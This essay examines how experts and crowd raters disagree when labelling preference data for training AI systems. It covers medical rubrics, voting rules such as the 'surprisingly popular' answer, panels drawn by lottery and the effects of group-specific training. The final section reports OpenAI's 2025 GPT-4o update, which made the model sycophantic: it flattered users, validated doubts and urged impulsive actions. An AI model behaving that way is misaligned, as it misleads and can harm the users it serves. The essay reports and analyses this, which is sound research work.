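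OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. According to OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), one physician wrote the conversation and rubric, another reviewed them, and a final adjudication resolved ambiguities. The team kept 525 of the 15,079 candidates it examined.

Physicians still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, usually two per case, and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so some of their agreement is due to chance. A rough correction for this gives a kappa of about 0.36, compared with about 0.80 for the mathematical proofs.

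Consistent differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their judgments, so the gaps between the three psychiatrists may be unusual. The criterion being judged accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the case. Schools of thought could still explain part of that 81.8%, for example if some physicians are strict about emergency referrals but lenient about other things. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate such patterns from inconsistency, because no physician judged the same case twice.

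Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing than when only the medicine was uncertain. They split on 28.0% of cases in which the prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant context. When the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Developers could therefore prevent some disagreements by writing fuller cases, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

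Clearer criteria can also help. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites research showing that vague criteria can lead raters to fall back on an overall impression. The three psychiatrists may have done this too, since their scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm were correlated at 0.91.

But developers can also raise agreement by removing disputed points from the task. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) told expert raters to look for omissions as well as errors, but to report only major ones and ignore ambiguous points. The share of correctness judgments on which all three raters agreed rose from 61% to 75%. Ignoring ambiguous points makes sense when the question is whether a puddle in a photograph is water or oil, but it would be a poor way to handle C's objection about disclaimers.

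Doctors can score badly on a rubric that other doctors wrote. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, while GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored 59.0. The physicians may have left out important information, or the criteria may reward details that a good doctor would not bother to write down.

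OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. A separate panel of physicians compared answers directly and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, a newer model, above physician-written ones. OpenAI also reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and that it turns their feedback into rubrics. A decision about one rubric criterion can therefore affect far more answers than a single rater's choice.

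OpenAI trains and tests ChatGPT using detailed guides to ideal and undesired behavior in conversations about mental health. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated model followed the company's guide in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. But clinicians who judged whether answers on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A model can therefore follow the guide consistently even though clinicians sometimes disagree about what a good answer is.

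### Which questions need which experts

A developer can learn what kind of disagreement two experts have by showing each the other's reasons and asking both to judge again separately. Separate judgments matter because long discussion can produce conformity instead of independent opinions, as Jafari and colleagues warn.

One qualified expert is enough when a fact or an accepted check can settle the question. For example, a pharmacist who overlooked the interaction between ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets will change her answer once a colleague points it out. The developer can record a single correct label and needs a second expert only to catch mistakes.

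Preference data should represent several schools when experts know the same facts, understand each other's reasons and still disagree in ways their profession accepts. Experts appear to disagree in this way about whether a chatbot must remind a distressed person that it is not a professional. Adding more psychiatrists who share A's outlook would not represent C's view. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start rating and storing it with their ratings, so that training methods designed for this can use both. A developer building a crisis line could also choose the approach that suits the service and disclose that choice.

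Experts have no special standing on what people want or should have to accept. A comedy writer may know which version of a sketch about an immigrant shopkeeper will get more laughs, but that doesn't entitle her to decide for the son of such a shopkeeper whether an accent joke is acceptable.

A single answer can raise all of these questions. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are having suicidal thoughts, and it replies with a helpline number, a reminder that it is an AI and an offer to alert a relative. Anyone competent can check the number. Psychiatrists from different schools of thought should judge the reminder. They can also advise on the risks of contacting a relative, but people who have been in that situation should have a say in whether a chatbot may offer to do it.

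## When is a dissenting rating a correction?

Two experts who disagree can read each other's reasons and judge again, but most preference data doesn't include this second round. Developers see only how many raters took each side, and if they use the majority label, they assume the larger side was right.

### How a vote buries a correction

Condorcet's jury theorem shows that the majority is likely to be right when raters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is more likely to be wrong, adding raters makes the majority even more likely to be wrong.

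| Number of raters | Majority is right if each rater is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A rater's average accuracy does not show which column applies to a given question. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, where a common misconception misleads them. They average 60%, but the majority vote of a 25-person panel is right on only 74% of the questions, rather than the 85% it would reach if raters were 60% accurate on every question. Adding raters can never raise the panel's accuracy above 75%, because a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong label on the questions affected by the misconception.

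McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, explain how competent people can end up in the second column. Shallow information is often common, while few people know the specialized information that contradicts it. In their numerical example, applied here to the ibuprofen question, 80% of raters would have a reassuring impression of the drug if the combination were safe, and 70% would if it were unsafe. Because the impression is slightly more common when the combination is safe, a rater who starts out undecided and has it should be 53% confident in the friendly yes. All of these raters vote for it. If the combination is in fact unsafe, the friendly yes wins with 70% of the vote, even though each rater reasoned correctly from what they knew.

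*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) measured a similar effect among art professionals, mostly gallery managers, who judged whether modern artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority of the panel was right only 10% of the time. Each professional sensibly assumed that expensive works are rare, so the vote counted the same assumption once for every person who held it.

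### What raters disagree about

A lone dissenter might therefore be the only person who knows the answer, but that isn't the case in most disagreements in preference data. Zhang and colleagues found disagreement on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% of those in MultiPref. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
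|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Answering versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. In one typical pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made the better gift, and the raters had to choose between a reply of 356 words and one of 53. Taste or different readings of an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

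Corrections are most likely in the last row, which covers pairs where an answer contained a falsehood or was otherwise broken, and raters either missed the problem or disagreed about how much it mattered. For example, one HelpSteer2 user asked for an efficient way to solve a problem in number theory. One answer named a method for factoring numbers, and the other named a method for listing primes. A rater without mathematical training could hardly have judged between them.

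Raters disagreed on 39% of MultiPref's pairs, and errors played a part in 14% of those disagreements, or roughly 5.5% of all pairs. The corresponding figure for HelpSteer2 is roughly 5.8%. In these cases, one side may have caught something that the other missed. These figures exclude errors that every rater missed, because those errors caused no disagreement.

These shares are approximate. The researchers built their categories from 100 contested pairs per dataset. When three of them labeled another 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6. They were also specialists in language technology, not in the subjects of the prompts. If a pharmacist prefers the longer answer because it contains a warning, someone who doesn't know that the warning matters could classify her disagreement as one about length.

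### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues next trained reward models on each dataset, using either majority labels or every individual rating. For new pairs of answers, they recorded the probability each model assigned to the answer it favored. If raters split evenly on a pair, that probability should be close to 50%.

| New pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every rating | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every rating |
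|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Raters disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Raters on both sides felt strongly | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

The models were about as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Each figure is an average over only 69 to 298 pairs, so differences of a point or two mean little, but a model sensitive to disagreement should have shown a much larger drop. A randomly chosen contested pair should also usually have a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. With majority labels, it did so 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

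Training on every rating made the models less certain about everything, but no better at identifying which pairs people disagreed on. This is probably because the model has no information about the raters of a new pair. It scores features such as length and format that raters preferred on average in training, whether or not people would disagree about the new pair. Reward models that also predict how widely opinions vary did somewhat better. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, a later paper from 2026, trains such models on the share of raters who preferred each response, using MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets.

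LLM judges were no more cautious. One judge named a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73.1% of the pairs raters agreed on. Judges also tended to mark down answers that asked the user for missing information. On ambiguous prompts, replies covering several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, and replies asking for clarification averaged 6.94. Such a judge could mark down the reply preferred by the nurse who wants a chatbot to ask a feverish baby's age before giving advice, even if half the human raters agreed with her.

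Keeping every contested pair also causes problems. In early experiments for Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. Some developers therefore try to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement before training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out ratings that it classes as logical errors and models the remaining disagreement. But it defines that disagreement narrowly, as two raters picking the same winner while one calls the loser "normal" and the other calls it "bad". A pharmacist who picks the opposite winner falls outside that definition. As *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues, how developers combine valid disagreements determines which interpretations a model can still learn from.

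### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Some dissenting ratings should be outvoted, because raters can be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for people who had scored exactly the same answer more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 and then at 15.

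The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same answer at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, meaning ratings from people who had no opinion to report, and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a rater gave the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, since it could seem balanced at one time and evasive at another. The researchers attributed four other cases to misreading or confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

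These labels depend on the researchers' judgment of what a person could care about, and the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. Their second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), better shows how often wording changes a judgment. For it, Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. On these, 70.8% of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

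If such a person is the lone dissenter on a comparison, leaving out their vote doesn't make the majority label any worse. A developer who keeps all dissent for the sake of diversity would train on some of these ratings as if they expressed values.

### Does filtering remove sincere dissenters?

The obvious remedy is to drop inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this and reported that 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped, but that figure appears to be the sum of two results in their appendix. There, 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%) flipped when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 (7.3%) flipped when only the less consistent half did. A developer who applied the filter would see only the first change. The test also used samples of five raters, small enough for some borderline verdicts to flip by chance.

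The 13-point shift in average ratings needs a similar correction because it is the difference between the two halves of the pool. Removing the less consistent half would raise the whole pool's average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

Whether the filter removes sincere dissenters depends on how it defines inconsistency. The researchers could not use repeated ratings here, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. Instead, they grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

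inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance for a random group of the same size from that rater's scores

They interpret a ratio far below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of "weakly structured or absent preferences".

This measure can penalize careful judgment. Suppose a theme contains five requests that range from nearly harmless to dangerous. One rater scores all five at 80 because she dislikes the topic, so her variance is zero and she looks consistent. Another scores them 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, giving higher scores to more dangerous requests. If his scores vary about as much across the rest of the dataset, his ratio is about 1, and he appears to have answered at random. The example is realistic for PluriHarms because Li and colleagues chose requests from across the range of harm.

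The filter also tends to remove raters who see less harm, since less consistent raters gave lower harm scores (the correlation between inconsistency and average score was −0.65). Li and colleagues had found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to see less harm, while people who had encountered more abuse online saw more. Traits like these explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% with their combinations included, but they suggest that a low harm score sometimes reflects a real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict inconsistency from such traits, so the filter probably does not single out a demographic group, but it could still reduce the share of an opinion held across all groups.

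A filter of this kind very likely removes some sincere dissenters along with the careless raters, though nobody has measured the proportion of each. The raters' ratios varied continuously rather than separating into a good group and a bad one, so any cutoff is arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Reasons, repeats and sources

Asking dissenters for more than a rating gives better evidence, and a written reason is the easiest kind to collect. Someone else can check a claim such as "ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" or understand an objection such as "the accent is the whole joke", but may be able to do neither with "B seemed nicer". Reasons also show when raters have understood a word such as "helpful" differently. Repeated ratings can't detect this, because each rater may apply their own definition consistently.

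People can give reasons for choices they never made. Most participants in Wu's experiment failed to notice when the researcher swapped their choices, so a fluent explanation written after a rating is weak evidence that the rater had that reason when choosing. The explanation is more useful for any claims in it that can be checked.

Asking a rater to judge the same pair again some days later tests whether the rater had a settled opinion, but one repeated choice is weak evidence. Suppose a lone dissenter is equally likely to be clicking at random or to hold a firm view. A random clicker makes the same choice again half the time, and someone with a firm view might do so 90% of the time. If the dissenter repeats the choice once, the probability of a firm view rises from 50% to 64%. If the dissenter repeats the original choice on each of three different pairs, it rises to 85%.

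Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a light version of this check adds 5–10% to the cost of collecting ratings. On a project with 10,000 items, raters would judge 500 of them twice. Adding reworded versions of some items brings the extra cost to 15–25%. A full program, with repeats after one or two weeks and interviews with raters, adds more than 50%.

A rater who answers consistently can still be wrong. Someone who firmly believes that ibuprofen is safe with any other drug will choose the friendly answer that says so every time, and so will the four lay raters who outvoted the pharmacist. To learn which side is correct, the developer has to check the answers against something outside the rater pool, such as a drug reference, a program's output or a mathematical proof.

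A developer can afford such adjudication by using disagreement and written reasons to decide what to check. Raters disagreed on about 4,100 of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs. If the sampled rate holds throughout, errors contributed to about 570 of these disagreements. An adjudicator who could pick out those pairs from the raters' reasons would need to check only about one in 18 of the dataset's pairs. Picking them out is hard, though, and the method misses every pair on which all four raters made the same mistake.

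### The surprisingly popular answer

When there is no reference to consult, raters' guesses about one another's answers can help. Prelec and colleagues propose asking each person which answer is right and what share of other people will choose each answer. They then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if another answer got more votes.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and also expect to be in the minority, because they can see why others would get it wrong. People who say yes have no reason to expect much opposition. As a result, the average prediction for "yes" is higher than its actual share of the vote, and "no" is surprisingly popular.

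To see why this can work, suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. People know roughly how the vote would go in each case, but not which case is real. Their predictions therefore fall between 60% and 90%. In reality 60% say yes, which is below almost any prediction, so the rule picks "no". More generally, each person predicts

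expected share = P(true) × share if true + P(false) × share if false

where "true" means that the answer under consideration is correct. In the model, a correct answer always gets more votes than it would have got if it were wrong. A prediction that mixes the two cases must then fall short of the actual vote, unless the person is already certain.

The researchers also showed why asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict others' answers. They constructed two cases with identical votes and confidence but different right answers. One is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which it isn't, and the other is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

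| In the model | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

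A method that uses only the first three rows must give both questions the same answer, so it will get one wrong. The rule picks the majority's answer on Columbia, so it does not simply favor minorities.

In the ibuprofen example, suppose 70 of 100 raters choose the friendly yes and expect 90% of the others to do the same. The other 30 choose the warning, but expect 80% to choose the friendly yes because few people know about the interaction. The average prediction for the friendly yes is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%. The friendly yes received only 70%, so the rule picks the warning.

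Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals. In the art study, it lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, which undid the panel's bias toward low prices.

The smallest gain came from the group most like the raters in many preference datasets. On 80 trivia questions answered by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the rule reduced errors by only 14%. These workers predicted a nearly even split, between 40% and 60%, on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. A 50:50 prediction contains no information about what others believe, so the rule then tends to give the same verdict as the majority.

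### Where the rule fails

The proof assumes an unlimited number of people who reason perfectly from what they know. Preference datasets typically have one to five raters per pair, and with so few, one careless rater can overturn a correct majority. Suppose four raters correctly choose answer A and expect 90% agreement, while a fifth clicks B without reading and guesses that the vote will split evenly. The average prediction for A is (4 × 90% + 50%)/5 = 82%. A received only 80%, less than predicted, so B wins under the rule. With 100 raters, five of them careless in the same way, A would receive 95% against a prediction of 88% and win. Developers would need either much larger panels for selected questions or a model that learns about raters from many questions at once, such as the one McCoy and Prelec developed.

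The rule can't supply knowledge that no rater has. If every rater believes that ibuprofen is harmless, there is no surprising minority to find. The rule can also pick the wrong answer when the evidence available to everyone is misleading.

Raters could also game the rule. Someone who wants B to win can choose B and predict that hardly anyone else will, which makes B's support look more surprising. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original rule assumes people don't vote strategically. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying raters by a formula that rewards accurate predictions and honest answers, but most rating platforms would have to change how they pay.

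Predicting how others will vote is harder for rankings than for pairs. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers at a time, and nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, too many for anyone to predict how often each will occur. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, asked people for only partial votes and predictions. With even a little information about predictions, their method beat conventional voting methods.

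The most serious misuse would be to apply the rule to questions without a right answer, because it produces a verdict anyway. McCoy and Prelec describe a study in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". About half said they would, and they predicted that 61% of other students would too. Those who refused predicted 30%. The average prediction was therefore about 46%, lower than the actual share, so wearing the sign was surprisingly popular, but that doesn't make it the correct choice. For the comic sketch about the shopkeeper, the rule might likewise show that the version without the accent joke had more support than people expected, but that wouldn't settle whether the shopkeeper's son should have to put up with the version that includes it.

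## Does changing who rates change the trained model?

Rules for combining votes can only use the judgments a developer has already collected, but the developer can also collect judgments from different raters. In theory, this changes the model wherever the new raters choose differently from the old ones. To measure the effect, researchers need data that record who made each choice, and few public datasets do.

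### Choosing a model on other people's behalf

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a survey of the rater's background and views. Its raters come from 75 countries, and the samples from the United States and the United Kingdom roughly match the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, some on any subject they liked and others on their values or an issue that divides people where they live. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

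The researchers used these ratings to simulate a small group choosing a model for everyone. Each group picked the model with the highest average rating among its members. Some groups were representative samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 Americans. Others had 100 members who were all men, all white or all at least 45 years old. The researchers drew many random groups of each kind and compared how well the chosen models suited the US public and the people whom the restricted groups had left out.

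Larger representative groups generally made better choices than smaller ones. Choices by groups of 100 men left the US public worse off than choices by representative groups of the same size. Choices by groups of 100 white people were better for the public on average than those of representative groups, but worse for non-white people.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose white people make up 70% of the public and rate model X at 70 and model Y at 66, while everyone else rates X at 55 and Y at 63. The public's average is then 65.5 for X and 65.1 for Y. If the gap between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 30 points, a group of 100 white people would give X the higher average about 91% of the time, and a representative group of 100 would do so only about 55% of the time. The all-white group more reliably picks the model with the slightly higher public average,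 but everyone else rates that model eight points below Y.

No choice of model would have pleased most people, since even the most popular one came first only 45% of the time when Americans compared it with up to three others.

Participants chose their own topics, so a group may have disliked a model partly because of what its members asked about. But people also disagreed when they asked almost the same thing, such as whether God exists. The average participant rated only 14 of the 21 models, but results were similar when the researchers filled in the missing ratings. They were also similar in the UK sample.

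The simulation resembles a company deciding which finished version of a model to release. It can't show how different raters would have changed a model during training, because Kirk and colleagues did not train one.

### A panel drawn by lot

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM to train models. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do. The researchers wanted a panel that resembled US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They let each group's share of the panel differ from its share of US adults by up to a tenth, so a group that makes up 20% of adults would get between 18% and 22% of the places. The largest panel that met all these quotas had 145 members.

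Many different panels can meet the same quotas, so the researchers chose among them with a lottery that makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Each rater i therefore has a known probability of selection, π_i, which tends to be high for people from groups that are scarce in PRISM, because most valid panels must include them, and low for people from groups that are overrepresented in it.

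Sana and colleagues trained models on this lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel and used only its members' choices. For the Soft Panel, they kept all 1,394 raters who had supplied usable choices and weighted each by π_i, so a rater with a 50% chance of selection counted five times as much as one with a 10% chance. Training minimizes a loss, which measures how badly the model fits the raters' choices. If L_i is the average loss on rater i's choices, then

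Hard Panel loss = (1/145) × the sum of L_i over the panel's members

Soft Panel loss = (1/145) × the sum of π_i L_i over all raters

Rater i appears in a share π_i of the panels the lottery could draw, so the Hard Panel loss averaged over all those draws equals the Soft Panel loss.

The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO. They tested the models against 75 rules for AI behavior from an earlier project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules and voted on them. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule and ranked the models' answers to every question five times. The table gives the results for the largest size, 8 billion parameters. Each model's score is the average number of the other four models it beat. The number of passes follows from the amount of training.

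| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes through the data | Score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | About 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | About 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the full pool's model, the Hard Panel's model won 61.8% of the time and the Soft Panel's model won 52.0% of the time. The five models ranked in the same order at all three sizes.

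### How much of the gain comes from representation?

The Hard Panel finished 11.8 points above an even split, and the Soft Panel only 2.0. If demographic balance explained the gain, we would expect the two panels to improve by similar amounts, since their losses are equal on average. Equal average losses do not rule out a gap between the finished models, but this gap suggests that something other than balance helped the Hard Panel.

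Luck is one possible explanation. Sana and colleagues drew a single panel, and their margins of error cover variation among questions and rankings but not among panels. Another 145 people who met the same quotas might have produced a better or worse model.

Repetition is another possible explanation. To give every model the same number of training steps, the researchers reused the smaller datasets many times. Among the four trained models, the ones whose data was repeated most scored highest. Sana and colleagues tested part of this explanation by shortening the Hard Panel's training until its model had changed about as much overall as the full pool's. Its lead in the average score shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50. But the shortened run still went through the data about 12 times, compared with twice for the full pool. The experiment also didn't include a model trained in the same way on ratings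 from a random panel of 145 people, chosen without quotas, which would have separated the effect of balance from that of repetition.

The Soft Panel offers a cleaner comparison because it used the same pairs as the full pool for the same number of steps. But the researchers also changed two things about the weighting. They weighted raters by their chance of selection, π_i, and divided each rater's influence by the number of pairs that person had supplied. In the full pool, someone with 80 pairs counted ten times as much as someone with eight. In the Hard Panel they counted equally, and in the Soft Panel their weights differed only by π_i. Limiting the influence of prolific raters may therefore explain some of the gain in both panel conditions. Testing this would require training on the full pool with equal weight for each rater.

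The panel also only partly represents Americans. Just 56 of its 145 members belonged to PRISM's US study group, while 27 were from the UK and most of the rest were from other countries. A retired Protestant in Britain could fill a place meant for one in Ohio, though their views on guns or health care may differ greatly. PRISM's own US sample contained more Americans and still lost to the panel 57.6% of the time. However, that sample also matched the census on fewer traits and did not weight raters equally, so the result does not show which difference mattered.

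Finally, GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and no Americans did. Its rankings were fairly consistent with one another, but they may still not reflect what the public meant by a rule. The rules also came from a vote, which favors widely shared values, so a model could follow them well and still tell the joke that the shopkeeper's son dislikes.

### Training on one group at a time

A more direct test is to train separate models on different groups' ratings of the same material. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. They trained seven language models on equal amounts of data from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black raters.

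| Groups compared | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

These differences were roughly 3 to 5 percentage points and appeared only in the quality the researchers had trained the models on. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings, for example, did not measurably change in emotional awareness.

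In each comparison, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women had rated the original answers as more toxic than men did, and models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers. Liberal raters and white raters had given lower marks for emotional awareness, and models trained on their ratings scored higher on it. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. If it scores emotional awareness more like liberal or white raters do, some of the apparent improvement may only reflect that similarity.

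The choice of which group's ratings to train on had a smaller effect than other decisions about the same data. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. Training on majority labels instead of individual ratings lowered toxicity by only 0.158. Members of the same group also disagreed considerably, which limits how much a model can learn from group membership.

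Effects are larger when the groups disagree on every question. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with US opinion surveys and kept only questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They then built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained three language models on them using several methods.

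On reworded versions of training questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. They sided with the group that supplied most of the answers even more often than its share. The earlier calculations for the ibuprofen question predict the same kind of exaggeration. The models also favored the larger group on questions that training had not covered, but less strongly. When the researchers had the models reason before answering, the models' answers roughly matched the proportions in the data.

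The order of training also mattered. Liu and colleagues took models that already favored one party and trained them further on evenly split data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, could remove the bias, but DPO left the models close to where they had started. DPO brought a strongly biased model back to even only when the opposing group had a clear majority in the data. Adding the missing raters late, at their correct share, may therefore not undo what the model learned without them.

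These conditions are more extreme than those in ordinary preference data. Every example from a group gave that group's majority answer, so the data left out dissenters within the group. The models also picked from numbered survey options, rather than learning from people's comparisons of two written replies.

### When the raters matter less

In ordinary preference data, the two answers in a pair may express nearly the same values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that language models took on subjects such as immigration and abortion at successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning usually changed these positions much more than preference training on a standard dataset did. With one dataset, fine-tuning raised a Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. DPO, a preference training method, changed the share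 of supportive, neutral or opposing answers by at most 13 points across three subjects.

This was not true of every method. One alternative to DPO raised support on climate change by 27 points. Preference training also changed the models' values more when the researchers built pairs whose answers clearly took different positions. New raters make little difference if the answers they compare don't address what they care about, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found when they simulated raters who all held one value.

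The model a developer starts from also limits the raters' influence. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma, including one of each that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. When this pair scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest.

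The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. The difference narrowed as they added data, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still showed a gap at that size. Sana and colleagues' panel supplied fewer than 6,000 comparisons. Their test of the panels was still fair in this respect, because every model started from the same Llama model, but a dataset that small may leave many of the original model's preferences in place.

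InstructGPT is the best-known evidence that a model can satisfy people who did not help train it. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on a second group of contractors, who were unscreened and produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the original contractors did. The reward models were also only 2.8 percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of contractors left out of their training than of those included.

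Both results are weak evidence that a different kind of rater would have agreed, because all the raters came through the same vendors. The second group's preferences do suggest that screening made little difference on average.

The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time, mostly because it did what the user had asked, and people with very different values can appreciate that. Ouyang and colleagues called for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

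The small fall in the reward models' accuracy could hide a consistent disagreement. Suppose the left-out contractors agreed with the others on most pairs but took the opposite side on some. On those pairs, a reward model that is normally right 72.4% of the time would be right 27.6% of the time. A fall of 2.8 points would then mean that the left-out contractors took the opposite side on about 6% of pairs. The overall accuracy would be the same whether those pairs were scattered at random or included every joke about immigrants.

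### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the feedback used to train GPT‑4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and withdrew the new version within days. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

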